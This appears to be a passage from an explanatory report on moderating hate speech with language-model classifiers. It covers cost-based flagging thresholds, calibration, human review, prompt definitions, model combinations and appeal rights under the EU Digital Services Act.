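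If half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers label 40% of those, then 37.5% of the unlabelled headlines are false, so people should trust unlabelled headlines a little more than before. But someone who thinks fact-checkers label 90% of false headlines would expect only 9% of the unlabelled ones to be false, and would trust them far too much.

X users who read a missing note as approval could make this mistake. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that users had asked Grok about, only 3.3% displayed a Community Note. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes confirming that a post is accurate, so readers can't tell a post that contributors have verified from one that nobody has checked.

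It is unknown whether hate-speech moderation has the same effect. A reader might assume that "refugees commit most of the crime in this town" is true because the platform left it up. But hate-speech policies generally don't depend on whether a claim is true, and when a platform removes a post instead of labelling it, most readers never learn that it acted. Both differences from fact-checking labels could weaken the effect. A visible label such as "hidden for hateful content" would be closer to the conditions of the original experiments.

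The evidence is weakest for the claim that visible mistakes cause distrust. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checks, media-literacy training and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in falsehoods, but also made true information seem less credible. Hoes and colleagues did not test what happens when people see a moderator make a mistake.

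More scepticism could do harm, because people already seem to doubt true news too readily. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 experimental articles that found people were worse at recognising true news than false news. In their own data, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true.

The closest evidence on hate-speech moderation comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which seeing a platform suppress posts about racism made Black Americans view the community more negatively. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether participants also became less willing to believe accurate news there. A new experiment could test this by showing people a feed with a few obvious wrongful removals, then asking them to judge true and false headlines from the same platform.

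## What reduces wrongful flags, and how much hate is missed in return?

A platform can always reduce wrongful flags by raising its threshold for flagging a post, but it will usually miss more hate. Human review can reduce both errors, though only for the posts that reviewers have time to read. Clearer rules in the prompt make some models more accurate but others less so. Appeals correct individual mistakes, but often too late to prevent harm.

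### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose a post has probability p of being hateful. Let C be the cost of acting against a harmless post, and M the cost of leaving a hateful one up. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pM, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed hateful post, C is 4, M is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. Of five posts that each have a 0.8 probability of being hateful, four should be hateful. Removing all five then does as much harm as leaving them all up, because one wrongful removal counts as 4 and four missed posts count as 1 each.

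For a model that outputs only yes or no, precision replaces p. At Twitter's prevalence, a classifier with Claude 3 Opus's error rates from the YouTube test would have 8.7% precision. Removing everything it flags would be worthwhile only if missing a hateful post were more than ten times as bad as wrongly removing a post.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts that score 0.8 are hateful. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested calibration on comments that annotators had judged for toxicity rather than hate. When a cheap commercial model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of annotators on average agreed. A platform that trusted these scores would remove many comments that about half the annotators found acceptable. Yadav also tested 14 larger models, but on only 56 comments.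 The average gap between stated probability and outcome ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six open general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. Hu applied temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant was about 9, which turns a score of 99.9% into 68%. The method reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It keeps posts ranked in the same order and never moves a score across 0.5, so it doesn't make a model better at telling hate from harmless speech. With a threshold of 0.8, though, many posts would drop below the threshold, so there would be fewer wrongful flags but more missed hate.

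Half of Hu's items were harmful, so a platform could not reuse those constants where hate is rare. It needs labels for its own posts in each language. Suppose a raw score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of hate in French but 20% in Turkish. A platform that weighs wrongful removals against missed hate the same way in both languages could then justify removal at 0.9 in French but not in Turkish. If no Turkish score reliably means 80%, the platform should not remove Turkish posts automatically, and would need Turkish-speaking reviewers to find and remove hate.

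There is little direct evidence on setting separate thresholds for each language, but HateDecide, the October 2026 evaluation by Paschalides and colleagues, tested separate thresholds for three English collections. It chose them for three models using 200 labelled texts from each collection. Macro-F1 rose in seven of the nine cases, by up to 6 points. A platform would need far more than 200 labels, because 200 random tweets would contain less than one hateful tweet on average.

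### Who decides what an error costs?

Companies can put a price on moderation errors, but that price may leave out most of the harm. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. That measure assigns no cost to an error when the person harmed stays on the platform, whether they were wrongly silenced or were a target of hate with nowhere else to go.

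Another approach is to ask users how bad each kind of error is. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked 160 people to rate a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. On the main scale, participants rated missed hate worse than wrongful flags (averages of −28.1 and −16.7), and a second scale gave the same order (−62 and −51). Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate than see an innocent person punished, which is the opposite of what these ratings suggest.

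These choices lead to very different thresholds:

| Source of the costs | Wrongful action | Missed hate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Ratings collected by Lammerts and colleagues | 16.7 | 28.1 | 0.37 |
| Yadav's main example | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |

The survey's threshold also depends on whether it includes the credit participants gave for correct decisions. They gave more credit for leaving harmless posts alone (36.3) than for catching hate (18.2), so including it raises the threshold from 0.37 to about 0.53.

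Broader surveys don't settle the ratio either. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that users in ten countries prefer some moderation, but that is compatible with any threshold in the table. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the digital-rights group EFF, quotes a principle that companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in their accuracy, but gives no number. An average over all users would also give little weight to small minorities, who may suffer most from both wrongful flags and missed hate.

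A single ratio is probably too crude. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues found in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* that Germans and Americans judged hateful posts mainly by the type of message and its severity. If missing a threat does more harm than missing an insult, threats should have a lower threshold for flagging.

### Milder actions

A milder action usually does less harm when the post is harmless, so it can justify a lower threshold. It may also prevent less harm when the post is hateful. Suppose that holding a post for an hour does 0.25 units of harm if the post is harmless and prevents half the harm, 0.5 units, if it is hateful. Holding the post is then better than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33.

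The milder option of holding also raises the threshold for removal. Compared with doing nothing, removal gains p − 4(1 − p) and holding gains 0.5p − 0.25(1 − p). Removal is therefore the best choice only when p exceeds 0.88, rather than 0.8 without the option to hold.

The 200 posts used earlier to illustrate thresholds show the effect on both errors. With one threshold at 0.5, the platform removes 30 harmless posts and misses 10 hateful ones. Suppose it instead removes posts that score above 0.8 and holds those between 0.3 and 0.8:

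| | Removed | Held | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 hateful posts** | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| **100 harmless posts** | 5 | 55 | 40 |

Wrongful flags double from 30 to 60, but only five of them lead to removal. The platform holds the other 55 harmless posts, and whether this is an improvement depends on how quickly it releases them.

There seems to be little evidence on how delays or reduced reach work in practice. Participants in the survey by Lammerts and colleagues disliked having a decision wait for a human moderator (−4.8) much less than either kind of error, but they disagreed widely about the wait. When a platform reduces a post's reach without telling its writer, the writer can't appeal.

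### Do clearer rules help?

Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt may help, because a model can misapply a rule it has never seen. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristic under attack and any exceptions. They combined most of these into prompts of varying detail and tested one small model each from the Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5 families on three datasets.

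The models reacted differently. With a definition, Llama missed less hate but wrongly flagged more harmless texts. Mistral, which tended to miss hate, made fewer wrongful flags. Flan-T5's macro-F1 was higher with any of the definitions than with none, rising from 72.2 to as much as 76.3 on HateCheck.

What the definition covered also mattered. These are Mistral's error rates on two groups of HateCheck sentences:

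| Prompt | Harmless sentences that resemble hate | Hate with altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 35% | 21% |
| Definition that mentions implicit hate | 28% | 20% |
| Definition that lists exceptions | 23% | 29% |
| Definition with both | 26% | 24% |

The exceptions reduced wrongful flags the most, but Mistral then missed more disguised hate. Mentioning implicit hate reduced both errors. (The paper prints the same figures for another group of hateful sentences in the last two rows, so some of them may be misprints.)

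Even Llama, the best model on HateCheck, still misclassified 93.75% of counterspeech sentences such as one calling anybody who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. The exceptions that Melis and colleagues tested covered attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions but not quotation, so the study can't show whether an explicit exemption for quoting hate would have helped.

HateDecide (Paschalides and colleagues) had less encouraging results when it gave seven models each collection's own definition. Across 28 comparisons, agreement with the labels clearly improved in 8, clearly fell in 8, and showed no clear change in 12. Even so, the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. In one case it corrected the verdicts on 7% of the texts and introduced new errors on 14%. The comparison left out GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

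Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into questions, such as whether a text targets people for a protected characteristic and whether it is abusive. For most collections, the text counted as hateful only if both answers were yes. On three collections, this clearly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. It corrected 1,255 wrongful flags by a small Qwen model that had labeled almost every comment hateful. But it cut the recall of another small model, Decider, from 76% to 17% on HateCheck. Neither OpenAI model clearly improved, and both caught more hate but with lower precision.

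Adjusting the threshold alone often worked as well as asking more questions. Across nine direct comparisons, adjusting the threshold was clearly better in three, asking more questions was clearly better in one, and there was no clear winner in the other five.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. Melis and colleagues compared many wordings and highlighted the best, which favours definitions because some wording may do well on a set of texts by luck. Paschalides and colleagues tested one definition per collection and counted only differences unlikely to be due to chance. When Melis and colleagues used each collection's own definition, macro-F1 rose in four of nine cases and fell in five, much like the HateDecide result.

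The definition of hate speech given to a model also affects how much it flags overall. A narrower definition improves a model that flags too much but worsens one that already misses hate, so studies of different models can reach opposite conclusions about the same wording.

Both studies measure agreement with existing labels, which is different from how well a classifier follows a given rule. A platform therefore needs to test each version of its rules on posts that people have labelled under that version, and count both wrongful flags and missed hate.

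### Sending uncertain posts to people

Let H be the cost of a human review, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Review is the best option when H is less than both pM and (1 − p)C. With C = 4, M = 1 and H = 0.2, the platform should leave a post up if p is below 0.2, remove it if p is above 0.95, and send it to a reviewer if p is in between.

Reviewers can save the most on posts near the threshold of 0.8, where the lower-cost automatic decision has an expected cost of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a post with a probability of 0.5. Yadav found that choosing posts for review nearest the cost-based threshold saved money, while choosing those with a calibrated probability near 0.5 did slightly worse than picking at random.

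The model's confidence was no better than chance at finding comments that divided annotators, which included sarcasm and coded language. Combining its answers to six narrower questions worked much better on the toxicity data, but was close to chance on a hate-speech collection. A platform that wants people to judge satire and reclaimed slurs therefore can't rely on low model confidence to find those posts.

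Hu measured the errors that remain when people review the half of the items about which a model is least confident. Among the items left to the model, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo 2 7B. Hu doesn't divide the remaining errors into wrongful flags and missed harm. Reviewing half of all posts is also unrealistic, since for a million posts it would take 5,000 hours at 100 posts an hour. The simulation of human review on Twitter suggests that a platform can prevent much of the exposure to hate with far less work, at least in languages where its classifier ranks posts well.

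Bachar and colleagues trained a second, simple model to predict when a language model's verdict was wrong. It used the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether its output marked the evidence or the policy as unclear. On posts about hate, violence, sex and self-harm, the second model sent 16% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts for human review. The published scores imply that these included about 105 of 150 errors. Conventional confidence measures caught slightly more errors but sent at least 37% of verdicts for review.

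Bachar and colleagues report that human review lowered the cost to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. But their formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice, by leaving it out of the missed errors and then subtracting its cost again. Counting it once would bring the total close to $127, because they assume that a review costs 64% as much as an error. The method would save more if reviews were cheaper. The formula also gives wrongful flags and missed hate the same cost, so the total can't show whether reviewers mainly cleared harmless posts or caught hate.

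Human review can also become unmanageable when posts differ from the classifier's training data. In a simulation by Lammerts and colleagues that penalised only errors, the best policy sent 20% of one classifier's decisions to people when the posts resembled its training data, but 99.6% when the tweets came from another collection.

### Second opinions and other models

Requiring several models to agree before flagging a post reduces wrongful flags but misses more hate. In Muminovic's YouTube test, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude all wrongly flagged the same comment only 12 times, so a rule requiring all three to agree would have had a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Its recall would have been somewhere between 44% and 72%, compared with 72% to 87% for the individual models. At Twitter's prevalence, those rates would give a precision of 28% to 40%, which is well above 8.7% but still too low for automatic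 removal at a threshold of 0.8.

A cheaper option is to use a stronger model only when the first one has low confidence. Paschalides and colleagues took the 20% of texts on which a small model called Laya had the lowest confidence and used GPT-6 Sol's answer instead. Macro-F1 rose by 2.5 to 7.1 points across all three collections. When they used GPT-5.6 Luna, which over-flags heavily on HateXplain, macro-F1 fell on that collection. They don't report wrongful flags and missed hate separately.

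Switching to a specialised moderation model often reduces wrongful flags but increases missed harmful items. The general models in Hu's test wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. All four specialised models wrongly flagged a smaller share, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The trade-off was better for a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B, which wrongly flagged 16.5% of harmless items instead of 85% and missed 21% of harmful items instead of 8%.

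### Conversational context

Showing the model the rest of the conversation should help it classify some posts correctly. "Get rid of them all" is harmless under a photo of garden slugs but may be hateful under a news story about refugees, so context could prevent a wrongful flag in the first case and a miss in the second.

It is unclear how much context would help in practice. Most tests show models a single text, and Hu's benchmark has only English, single-turn items. Context can also mislead a model, which might attribute a hateful post earlier in the thread to the person condemning it. It also wouldn't fix the counterspeech errors in HateCheck, where each sentence can be understood on its own. A fair test would give a model the same posts with and without their threads and report both error rates.

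### Notice and appeal in the European Union

Three articles of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) give people a way to challenge mistakes that remain.

Article 17 requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for demotions, suspended payments and account suspensions as well as removals, by the time the restriction starts. The statement must also explain how to challenge the decision. The writer of a demoted post therefore has a right to learn about a penalty they would otherwise be unlikely to notice.

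If a complaint under Article 20 shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, but the law might not require a person to read every complaint. According to a 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the Act's introduction requires human review of complaint "systems", which could allow general supervision. EFF recommends a stricter standard, under which human moderators decide appeals promptly and users can explain the context.

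If a user wins a dispute before an outside body under Article 21, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't normally have to pay the platform's costs, unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body usually has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the platform ignores the decision, the user may still need to go to court.

### What an appeal can and cannot repair

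An appeal can restore a post, lift a suspension and remove a penalty from someone's record. People who reported hate speech that the platform left up can get it removed by complaining, but removal doesn't undo the effect on targets who have already read it.

A successful appeal can restore a post too late for it to matter. If a platform removes a post about how to vote when an election is ten days away, and an outside body takes 90 days to overturn the decision, the post returns 80 days after the vote. Compensation may be possible, but it can't put the post back into the debate before the vote. Appeals about elections therefore need to be decided within hours, or a person needs to check the post before the platform removes it.

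Appeals also help only the people who make them. In the earlier example of 2,000 wrongful removals, 90% stayed in place. Suppose a quick reversal reduces the harm of a wrongful removal from 4 to 1. The average harm is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, which lowers the removal threshold only from 0.80 to 0.79, so a right of appeal is a poor reason for a platform to remove posts more readily.

An appeal cannot correct a rule that is too broad. If the policy bans a slur in every context, a careful reviewer will uphold the removal of a post that quotes the slur to condemn it.
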